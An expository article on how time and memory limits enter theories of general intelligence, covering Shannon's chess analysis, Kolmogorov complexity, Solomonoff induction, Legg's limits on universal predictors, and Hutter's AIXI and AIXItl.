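# Computational resource bounds in theories of general intelligence

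## Programs, running time and memory: the basic ideas

A resource bound is a fixed limit on the time a computation may take, the memory it may use, or both. Theories of general intelligence try to define mathematically what it would mean for a single agent to do well at a very wide range of tasks. Some describe an ideal agent with unlimited time and memory and leave the bounds for later. Others include the bounds in the definition of intelligence, since any agent that could be built has a finite computer and a limited time to act. Both kinds of theory use terms from computer science, and chess is a convenient example for explaining them.

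### A perfect chess program

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described a procedure that plays chess perfectly. It lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each of those moves, and so on until every line of play ends in checkmate or a draw. Every line ends because the rules declare a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The procedure then works backwards from the final positions. When White is to move, White can win if at least one move leads to a position that White can win, and has lost if every move leads to a win for Black. Otherwise the position is a draw. A programmer today can write this in a few dozen lines of code, most of them describing how the pieces move.

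Chess has too many lines of play for a machine to examine them all. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 such pairs then has 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, variations. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the arithmetic gives about 10¹⁰⁶. Even a machine a trillion times faster would need about 10⁹⁴ years.

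Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that lists every possible chess position with the correct move. A player using it would need almost no time, since each move takes a single look-up, but the dictionary would have around 10⁴³ entries, all of which would have to be worked out beforehand. The search program needs very little memory, because it can discard each line of play once it has recorded the result, but it would run for longer than any machine could last.

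### Program length and Kolmogorov complexity

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so a definition of length must specify a computer, usually a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to move a head along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at each step. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine and its input. It can therefore run every program. Each program is a string of bits, and its length is the number of bits.

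The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x and halt:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the universal machine and p ranges over its programs. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs to print most strings. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs are shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2ᶜ of the strings of length n can be shortened by more than c bits. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

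The length of a string's shortest program depends on the reference machine, but the difference between two machines is bounded. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard bound as |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C, where C depends on the two machines but not on x. The constant is essentially the length of an interpreter, a program that lets the first machine run any program written for the second. An interpreter of a few thousand bits is negligible for a gigabyte of data, but it can be much longer than the shortest program for a fifty-bit string. For any single string, it is also possible to choose a machine that gives it a very short program. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, allow that the choice of machine may matter in practice, even though theorists often treat it as irrelevant in the limit.

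No program can compute K(x) for every x. One can run in parallel all the programs shorter than the best one found so far, and lower the estimate whenever one prints x and halts. But some of them will usually still be running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever halt. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes K as approximable only from above.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't depend on running time. Shannon's dictionary of perfect chess moves has 10⁴³ entries, far more than anyone could store, but by this measure it contains hardly more information than the rules of chess. Its complexity is at most tens of thousands of bits, because the exhaustive search program, applied to each position in turn, would eventually print the whole dictionary.

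### Time, memory and rates of growth

Running time is the number of basic steps a computation takes, and memory is the number of tape cells (or bits) it uses. A machine that reaches at most one new cell per step cannot use much more memory than time, but it can use far less, as the chess search does.

For most problems, the useful measure is how the running time grows with the input size, n. Growth is polynomial if the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if each extra unit of input multiplies the time by a constant factor, as with 2ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

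| Input size n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | 27,000 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

At n = 100, the cubic method finishes in a thousandth of a second. On a computer a thousand times faster, the cubic method can handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, while the exponential method can handle inputs only ten units larger. Polynomial running time is only a rough stand-in for practicality, since a running time of n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but far too slow to be useful.

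Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by growth rates of this kind. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time, even on the worst inputs. In 2002, three computer scientists in Kanpur became the first to prove that P includes the problem of deciding whether a number is prime (MIT Technology Review, *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021).

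NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed Sudoku grid certifies that the puzzle has a solution, and an algorithm can check the grid quickly even if finding it took a long time.

Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same remains open, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted in December 2026. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

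Many researchers had long assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it about 25 years ago. It holds that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. The task in 3-SAT is to find out whether some setting of on-off switches meets a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis by finding faster algorithms. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review of the two results, together with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis. Even a confirmed disproof would not settle P versus NP, because a running time can grow more slowly than any exponential and still outgrow every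 polynomial. An example is 2 raised to the square root of n, which at n = 10,000 already gives the 40 trillion years in the table. Claims that a problem "requires" a certain amount of time still need care, because often people know only how long the best available method takes.

Growth rates describe families of problems with larger and larger inputs, so they don't apply to chess on the ordinary board, which is a single finite game. The figure of 10¹²⁰ is the amount of computation required by one particular method of playing it.

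### Agents and environments

A theory of general intelligence needs a setting that covers tasks whose rules the agent has to discover, as well as tasks like chess, whose rules are fixed and known. The common choice is a loop between an agent and an environment. In each cycle of the loop, as Hutter defined it in 2003, the agent takes an action and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action from the whole history so far, and the agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can over its lifetime. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives chess as an example, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

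The policy and the environment can both be programs, each writing its output where the other reads its input. If the designer knows the environment's program, and the lifetime and the set of possible actions are finite, finding the best policy is easy in principle. The designer can work through every possible course of behaviour and keep the best, which generalizes the exhaustive chess program. Hutter remarks that assuming a completely known environment has "trivialized everything". The general problem is interesting because the agent does not know which environment it is in and must learn about it from the history.

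In this version of the loop, the environment waits until the agent chooses, but most real environments don't. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses a loop with a clock, in which an agent that is still thinking produces a null action while the world moves on. The paper therefore separates the agent function, which maps histories to actions, from the agent program, which runs on a particular machine and produces that mapping. Suppose a chess program finds the best move in every position but takes an hour each time. In a five-minute game, the agent function it implements produces only null actions, so the program loses on time.

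### Specification, algorithm, feasible algorithm

A specification defines the right answer. An algorithm is a procedure guaranteed to reach that answer in finitely many steps, and a feasible algorithm does so within the time and memory available. Mistaking one of these for another is easy and causes much confusion about idealised agents.

Kolmogorov complexity is exactly defined, but no algorithm can compute it. Algorithms for perfect chess exist, but nobody has found a feasible one. Shannon pointed to a feasible algorithm for Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from piles. The player writes the size of each pile in binary, lines the numbers up as if to add them, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. A winning move leaves the opponent in such a position, so the player can find one without searching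 through possible continuations of the game.

Sometimes specifying a problem is the hard part. Hutter observes that unlimited computation would make optimal chess and NP-complete problems trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because defining those problems properly is already a challenge. He offers his ideal agent, AIXI, as a definition of this sort, and in 2012 he called it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

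Russell and Subramanian were more worried about the step from an algorithm to a feasible one. They call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) points out that this requirement concerns computability and does not limit complexity. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a calculatively rational chess program picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

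However, the failure of one algorithm does not show that a task is infeasible. In a case that Eurasia Review describes, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. The number of possible round trips has almost 99,000 digits, far more than the chess figure, so no computer could ever compare the trips one by one. Yet by May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter trip existed, using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. They raised a lower bound on the length of every possible trip until it equalled the length of Helsgaun's.

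### Knowing what to compute, and computing it in time

Shannon proposed a chess program that would accept imperfect play. It would look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a rough formula: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors such as mobility and weak pawns. An exact evaluation has only three values, for won, drawn and lost positions. These are enough for a player with unlimited computation, for whom any winning position is as good as mate in one. A player with limited computation also needs to distinguish easy wins from difficult ones. Limits on computation therefore affect what is useful to know about a position, as well as how quickly the player can find it out.

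How much of intelligence is knowing what to compute, and how much is computing it within a budget? This question runs through the whole subject. In chess, a description of what to compute fits on a page, and strong players differ from weak ones almost entirely in how well they compute it within a budget. Genewein and colleagues take a similar view of AI more broadly. They argue that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better prior assumptions and better shortcuts. Their argument is strong for tasks that somebody has already specified, but weaker for Hutter's example of driving a car, where the specification is missing.

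There are two research traditions on the question. The first begins with agents that have unlimited computation. Ray Solomonoff worked out how a predictor of this kind should learn from data, and Marcus Hutter extended the theory to agents that act, with AIXI and its time-limited version. The second tradition begins with limited agents. Herbert Simon studied decision-makers who stop searching when they find a good enough option, I. J. Good included the time and effort spent deliberating in his account of rational choice, and Stuart Russell studied how to design the best agent for a given machine.

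Hutter disagrees with Russell and Subramanian about whether the ideal is a good place to start. Hutter favours working from the top down, deriving practical methods as approximations to a general principle, and cites heuristic game-tree search as a case where this worked. Russell and Subramanian suspect, though they admit they cannot prove it, that simple designs which eventually reach the right answer may be poor starting points for agents that have to reach a good one soon. The search in Shannon's chess program supports Hutter's view, since it is the exhaustive search cut short. But a search that stops after a few moves needs a scoring formula to rank most of the positions it reaches. The exhaustive program does not provide one, so Shannon had to draw on what chess players already knew.

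## Short programs that learn to predict any computable sequence

Shannon could write down a perfect chess procedure because he knew the rules of chess. An equally crude search also works when the rules are unknown. The simplest case is prediction, where a source emits a sequence of bits and a predictor guesses each bit before seeing it. The guesses do not affect the source, so the predictor only has to learn, not plan.

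### Prediction by majority vote

Suppose the source is a program of n bits that takes at most t steps to produce each bit of its output. Whoever builds the predictor knows n and t but has no idea which program it is. The predictor can work as follows:

1. List all 2ⁿ programs of n bits as candidates.
2. Run every candidate until it outputs its next bit, and remove any candidate that takes more than t steps.
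3. Predict the bit that most of the remaining candidates have output.
4. Observe the true bit, remove every candidate that output the other one, and go back to step 2.

The source's own program is one of the candidates and is never removed. Whenever a prediction is wrong, at least half of the candidates have output the wrong bit, and step 4 removes them. After n mistakes only the source's program can remain, so the predictor makes at most n mistakes, however long the sequence. Learning theorists call this the halving algorithm. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) credits Littlestone with using it in 1988 to prove limits on the number of mistakes.

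Voting can prevent many mistakes. A simpler predictor would use the first candidate on the list that fits the data so far, and move on to the next whenever that one fails. If the list runs from simple programs to complex ones, this predictor always uses the simplest explanation that fits. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) showed that it can make m − 1 mistakes when the source is number m on the list. For example, if there are a million candidates, where candidate i outputs i ones and then zeros forever, the source could be the last of them. The simpler predictor would then predict that the zeros start at every step after the first, and make 999,999 mistakes. The voting predictor would make at most one, because the majority predicts a one at almost every step until the zeros start.

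In the worst case, no predictor can make far fewer than n mistakes. An n-bit program can consist mostly of arbitrary bits that it prints, and the earlier bits provide no information about the later ones.

The code for the voting predictor is a few lines long whatever n is, since a larger n changes only one number in it, but its running time grows quickly with n. If each candidate program gets 1,000 steps per bit, then for n = 20 the predictor runs about a million programs, takes about 10⁹ steps per prediction and makes at most 20 mistakes. A computer that performs a billion steps per second could make each prediction in about one second. The table extends the calculation to larger n, on a machine a billion times faster.

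| Program length n | Candidates | Steps for one prediction | Time at 10¹⁸ steps per second | Most mistakes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1 nanosecond | 20 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 millisecond | 40 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 19 minutes | 60 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 38 years | 80 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³³ | 40 million years | 100 |

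Each extra bit of program length raises the maximum number of mistakes by one and doubles the computation. The times apply while every candidate program is still running, and later predictions take less computation as candidates drop out. But at n = 100, the machine would need 40 million years to predict the first bit.

Some sets of candidates allow a shortcut. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) gives the example of thresholds, where the unknown rule labels a number 1 if it lies above some cut-off and 0 otherwise. The cut-offs that fit the data form an interval, so a program can get the result of the vote by storing the interval's two ends and comparing each new number with the midpoint, without evaluating every candidate. Arbitrary programs have no such order, and if secure pseudorandom generators exist, no fast shortcut can work for all of them.

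The time limit t matters as much as the length limit. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that many functions have a short program but take a very long time to compute. A learner that limits only the length of its candidate programs may need unbounded time to compute what one of them predicts.

### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that requires neither n nor t. Without a limit on program length, there are infinitely many candidates, so equal weights would all have to be zero. Solomonoff instead gave a program of k bits the weight 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

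*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains why this weighting is still a kind of equal vote. If we pad every shorter program to some large length L with arbitrary bits that it never reads, a program of k bits appears in 2ᴸ⁻ᵏ versions among the 2ᴸ programs of length L. Its share of the vote is therefore 2⁻ᵏ, however large L is. Short programs count for more because they have more versions. The weight is also the probability of getting that program by flipping a coin for each bit.

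The Solomonoff prior of a string x adds up the weights of all the programs that fit it:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

"Minimal" means that the program has no unread padding at the end, so each program counts only once. The predictor gives the probability that the bit after x is a 1 as M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x0 and x1 are the string x followed by a 0 or a 1.

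Suppose only three programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and outputs a 1 next, while the other two are 13 and 14 bits long and output a 0. Their weights are in the ratio 16 to 2 to 1, so the predictor assigns a probability of 16/19, or about 84%, to a 1.

The proof that this works is short. Let K be the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence, and let pᵢ be the probability that the predictor assigned to the actual i-th bit.

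- The source's program fits the data at every stage, so M(x) never falls below 2⁻ᴷ.
- The product of all the pᵢ so far is at least M(x), and hence at least 2⁻ᴷ.
- Taking logarithms, the sum of −log₂ pᵢ is at most K.
- Since 1 − p is never greater than −ln p, the total error, Σ (1 − pᵢ), is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K.

*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states the bound with an added constant because it allows any prior that matches M up to a constant factor. It also gives Solomonoff's bound for random sources, such as a coin with a 70% chance of heads. No predictor can foresee the individual flips, but the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If a program of k bits computes the source's probabilities, the squared differences add up to at most about 0.35k on average, again plus a constant.

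The bound does not depend on the length of the sequence or the running time of its source. It holds for every computable sequence, including atypical ones. If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, for example, the total error over the infinitely many digits is at most 693. Random guessing would exceed that total after about 1,400 digits.

A similar guarantee compares Solomonoff's predictor with others. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, measures a predictor's loss as the sum of −log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th symbol. On any sequence, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most k bits more than a predictor with a k-bit program. This limit does not grow with the length of the sequence, so if any computable method does well on some data, Solomonoff's does nearly as well.

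The bound limits how many errors occur, but not when they occur. A short program can print a trillion ones followed by zeros for ever, and the predictor will then make a serious error a trillion bits into the sequence, when the evidence strongly supports predicting another one. The size of the bound also depends on the reference machine, and Young notes that a poor enough choice can make it arbitrarily large.

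K measures the complexity of the whole source, including parts that nobody wants to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe a classifier that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple but the source of the films is extremely complex, so the standard bound is very weak for the labels. When only some of the bits follow a computable pattern, the total error on those bits has no fixed limit for some patterns. It can grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the sequence's length, and they proved that it cannot grow much faster than the square of that logarithm. The sum of the squared errors stays finite. Their limit on that sum is exponential in the length of the pattern's program, but for classification rules that run within a fixed time limit they adapt the halving algorithm to prove a polynomial one.

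Rathmanner and Hutter regard the weights as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be right. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is sceptical because the guarantee requires only that every source have some positive weight. If the source has weight w, the total error is at most ln(1/w), whatever the reason for that weight. Sterkenburg's objection seems correct about the guarantee of eventual success. The preference for short programs affects how soon success comes, since it makes the bound proportional to the length of the source's program. That is an advantage if the sources people meet tend to have short programs, but the theorem does not establish that they do.

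### Why no computer can run it

A computer cannot calculate M(x) or K(x) exactly because it cannot determine which of the programs still running will eventually print x. It can add up the weights of the programs that have already printed x, but it cannot calculate how far this total is below the true value of M(x). The prediction is a ratio of such totals, so further computation can raise or lower it.

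In practice, someone would have to stop the calculation and use the current estimate. Sterkenburg argues that this gives up the theory's main attraction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which cannot learn every computable sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise concludes that no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run.

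Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Given the predictor's code, anyone can write a program that repeatedly runs the predictor on the bits so far and outputs the opposite of its prediction, so the predictor is wrong about every bit. The program consists of the predictor plus a loop and an instruction to flip a bit, so it is barely longer than the predictor and only slightly slower.

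The argument also applies to predictors that give probabilities instead of definite predictions. The program can output whichever bit has the lower predicted probability, so the true bit never gets a probability above one half. Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's project of an inductive logic. Putnam showed that no computable method can detect every computable pattern.

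No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. If one could, a finite program could generate the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted, and the predictor's total error on that sequence would be infinite. But its total error on any sequence generated by a finite program is finite.

The contradiction disappears for machines that can consult a shared oracle about one another's output, which Kusum (2026) studies in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, where any definite answer would produce a contradiction. The best predictor for such machines is itself one of them. However, no computer could implement the oracle, because that computer could then run a universal predictor.

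### How complex a powerful predictor must be

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, but one might still learn every reasonably simple sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a short program could learn all of these simple sequences. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and to learn a sequence, a predictor only had to eventually stop making mistakes.

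Some short predictors can learn very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. But Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

The proof uses the opposite-bit sequence. A predictor never learns its own opposite-bit sequence, so if it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, its opposite-bit sequence must have complexity greater than n. That sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity cannot be much below n.

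Legg also showed that slightly more than n bits are enough. The predictor uses them mainly to store h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. Before each prediction, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough bits, and ignores the others. It then copies the next bit from one of the h programs whose output matches the data so far.

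Without h, the predictor could not tell a slow program from one that is stuck. Writing h down takes about n bits. No algorithm can compute h from n, since such an algorithm would make the predictor short and contradict the theorem.

Legg also proved that, for any consistent system of mathematical axioms, there is some value of n beyond which the axioms cannot be used to prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

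Suppose such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one about a predictor for the chosen n, and print that predictor. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus the number n, and n = 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write. Yet it would print a predictor with a complexity of about a million bits, which is impossible for a program so much shorter. Legg suggested that the threshold would be around n = 1,000 for reasonable axioms and reference machines, but did not derive the figure.

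Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out proofs of only one very strong guarantee, covering every sequence up to complexity n, however slowly the sequence's program runs. Weaker guarantees can still be proved, and the proof for the majority-vote predictor takes one paragraph.

### Why the majority vote succeeds

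The majority-vote predictor may look like a counterexample to Legg's first theorem. Its code is a few lines long, yet it learns every sequence that an n-bit program can produce within the time limit, and n can be arbitrarily large.

The predictor also has an opposite-bit sequence, and once n is large enough, the program for that sequence fits within n bits and is therefore one of the candidates. But to output a single bit, the program has to run the predictor, which runs 2ⁿ candidates for up to t steps each. This takes about 2ⁿ times as long as the limit allows, so step 2 removes the program before the first prediction. Raising t would not help, because the predictor would become proportionally slower, and so would the program for its new opposite-bit sequence.

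Legg gave a more general version of the result. After seeing n bits, one fixed short predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, and uses the first one that fits the data to predict the next bit. It eventually learns any sequence whose program produces its n-th bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps (for all large n), no matter how complex the sequence is. Any faster-growing computable time limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, would also work. So the sequences that only long predictors can learn are extremely slow to generate, and Legg describes them as practically impossible to compute.

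Opposite-bit sequences can still matter in practice, because the majority-vote predictor avoids them only by being vastly slower than any source it has to predict. If a predictor answers in a millisecond, an ordinary computer can generate its opposite-bit sequence at nearly a thousand bits per second. An opponent with a copy of the predictor and slightly more computing power can make it fail every time.

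Legg thought that limiting only the source's running time was too easy a fix, because it makes learning in the limit trivial for a predictor with unlimited time. Legg considered it more promising to restrict the predictor as well and ask how quickly it learns, although the analysis would be much harder. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, similarly argue that efficient learning needs a theory of descriptions that run within a time limit and a theory of how hard such descriptions are to find. In the majority-vote problem, a description of n bits that runs in t steps per bit exists by assumption, and almost all the work goes into finding it.

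Legg's first theorem also holds for complexity measures that include running time, as long as flipping one bit adds little complexity. One such measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time per bit to the program's length. The majority-vote predictor is a short program, but it takes up to 2ⁿ × t steps per bit, which adds up to n + log₂ t to its complexity, or about n + 10 when t = 1,000. By this measure the predictor is as complex as the theorem requires, and nearly all of its complexity comes from its running time.

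## AIXI and its time-limited version

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent for settings where its actions affect what it sees next. It therefore has to plan as well as learn, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which cannot affect the sequence it predicts. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

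### The AIXI equation

Suppose the agent lives for m cycles. In cycle i it takes an action aᵢ and receives a percept eᵢ, which consists of an observation and a reward rᵢ. AIXI uses a version of the Solomonoff prior whose programs take actions as input:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length(q)), over all programs q that output e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ

In cycle k, AIXI then takes the action

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

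The letter after each "max" or "Σ" marks the quantity that varies. The equation is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. Each program q is a possible environment. It reads the agent's actions one at a time and outputs a percept after each. A program counts only if it reproduces every percept so far from the agent's actions so far.
2. A program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, as in Solomonoff's predictor.
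3. The term rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
4. The alternating sums and maxima form a plan, which starts from the last cycle and works backwards. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each maximum assumes that the agent will respond with its best action.
5. The "argmax" picks the action that begins the best plan. AIXI repeats the whole calculation after the next percept.

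AIXI plans using Shannon's exhaustive chess search, except that it takes a weighted average over percepts where the chess search assumes the opponent's best reply. Strictly, the weights should be divided by their total to give probabilities, but Hutter omits this step because it doesn't change which action is best.

For example, suppose an agent has two buttons and only two programs still fit its history. In both, the left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button always gives 0 in the first program, which is 10 bits long, and 1 in the second, which is 12 bits long. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one cycle left, AIXI presses the left button, since its reward of 0.5 is higher than the right button's expected reward of 0.2.

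With n cycles left, pressing left every time earns 0.5n. Pressing right once reveals which program is correct, so AIXI can then use the better button for the remaining cycles, earning 0.6n − 0.4 on average. The two plans are equally good at n = 4, and from n = 5 AIXI tries the right button first. AIXI explores when enough cycles remain for the information to increase its expected total reward, so the equation needs no separate rule for exploration.

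The equation also does not penalize computation. Hutter gives the example of decrypting an RSA message when the agent knows only the public key. A short program can do this by factoring the key, so AIXI needs very little experience to learn the task. The program would take impossibly long to run on a key of realistic size, but AIXI's learning speed is measured in interaction cycles, not running time.

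### What the definition guarantees

After any history, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI, if the expectation is an average over all computable environments, weighted by program length on the chosen reference machine. This follows directly from the equation, which picks the action that maximises this expected reward. Hutter also uses this quantity to rank agents by intelligence, so AIXI comes top by construction. In his ranking, one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward is at least as high after every possible history.

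Hutter's main claim is stronger. He expects, but does not prove, that no other agent could learn to solve problems significantly faster than AIXI, measured in cycles. The main obstacle to a proof is that the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor has no counterpart for agents. For example, suppose that in one environment, pressing the left button first gives reward 1 forever and pressing the right button first gives 0 forever, while in another the buttons are reversed. Both environments have short programs, but any agent that succeeds in one fails completely in the other. A bound on lost reward therefore cannot depend only on the length of the environment's program.

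Better guarantees exist for narrower classes of environment. Hutter showed that if a single policy eventually approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, then an agent that plans with a weighted mixture over that class does so too. Such a policy exists for repeated choices between buttons with fixed odds of reward, but not for the class of all computable environments, because that class includes the irreversible pair above.

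Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions converge to the truth. However, it generally does not learn what would have followed from actions it never takes.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this does not distinguish AIXI from other policies, since every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two policies that differ, they find a history after which the two act differently. They then construct a computable environment that leads to this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the first policy would, and 0 forever if it does not. The second policy does worse there, so it cannot do at least as well in every environment.

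### How AIXItl chooses an action

Hutter first tried to make AIXI computable by limiting it to environment programs of at most l bits that run within t steps. The agent still has to search through every possible plan. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 20 cycles, there are 4²⁰, or about 10¹², possible sequences of events, and up to 2ˡ programs to evaluate on each. The result would also be weak. In chess, this agent would be sure to match only players that use brute-force search within time t, which Hutter notes are very poor.

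AIXItl instead limits the policies, and considers all policy programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, whatever method they use. The majority-vote predictor also ran every program within its limits, but it could remove any that made a mistake. An agent sees only the result of the action it took, so it cannot judge the other candidates this way.

AIXItl requires each policy to output, along with each action, an estimate of the total reward it would earn from then on if it stayed in control. If any estimate were allowed, a trivial program that output an enormous number would always be selected. Hutter therefore admits only policies for which it can be proved that, after every possible history, the estimate is no higher than the policy's true expected reward under ξ.

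No program can compute that expected reward exactly, but a program can approximate it from below. Hutter's example is a policy that works through environment programs for a fixed number of steps, adds up the reward it has confirmed, and outputs the total as its claim. More computation could only raise the total, so the claim is never too high. With enough steps, such policies get arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected reward.

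The complete procedure has a setup stage (steps 1 and 2) and a loop:

1. Generate every string of P bits, and check whether it is a proof, in some fixed formal system, that a particular policy never overstates its expected reward. Keep every policy that has such a proof.
2. Discard policies longer than l bits.
3. Run all the remaining policies on the history so far. If a policy gives no answer within t steps, stop it and set its claim to 0.
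4. Take the action proposed by the policy with the highest claim.
5. Add the resulting percept to the history and return to step 3.

Each policy keeps its working memory from one cycle to the next, so it can build on earlier computation. It also has to handle a history that other policies may have produced, because AIXItl can follow a different policy in every cycle.

### What AIXItl costs

There are 2ˡ programs of l bits, and AIXItl may have to run each of them for t steps, so one action takes about t × 2ˡ steps. Including shorter programs at most doubles this figure. The setup stage has 2ᴾ strings to check, and Hutter estimates that each check takes about P² steps, so setup takes about P² × 2ᴾ steps.

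The table assumes l = 50 and t = 10⁹, which allows each policy one second per action on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. AIXItl itself runs on a machine a billion times faster.

| Stage | Formula | Steps | Time at 10¹⁸ steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | t × 2ˡ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 13 days |
| Proof search, P = 100 | P² × 2ᴾ | 1.3 × 10³⁴ | 400 million years |
| Proof search, P = 200 | P² × 2ᴾ | 6.4 × 10⁶⁴ | 2 × 10³⁹ years |

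Fifty bits is about six characters of text, so even this budget covers only tiny policies. At l = 100, or about twelve characters, each action would take 40 trillion years. The proof search takes even longer, because a proof about a policy must specify the policy and then reason about it, so P is much larger than l. Hutter expects the search to take far longer than all the agent's cycles in any reasonable lifetime, although AIXItl runs it only once.

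AIXItl's own program is short. It consists of a fixed amount of code and the three limits, and the number of bits needed to store the limits grows with their logarithms. AIXItl takes 2ˡ times as long to run as the agents it matches. Hutter would have preferred an agent that runs in time t and matches every other agent that runs in time t, but he thinks such an agent may not exist.

### Which rivals it matches

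Hutter proved that AIXItl always acts on a claim about expected reward at least as high as that of any policy within its limits. Such a policy has length at most l, runs for at most time t per cycle, and has a proof of at most P bits that it never overstates its expected reward. He says, roughly, that if any computable solution to the problems of AI exists, AIXItl is one, but this is true only of solutions that come with such a proof.

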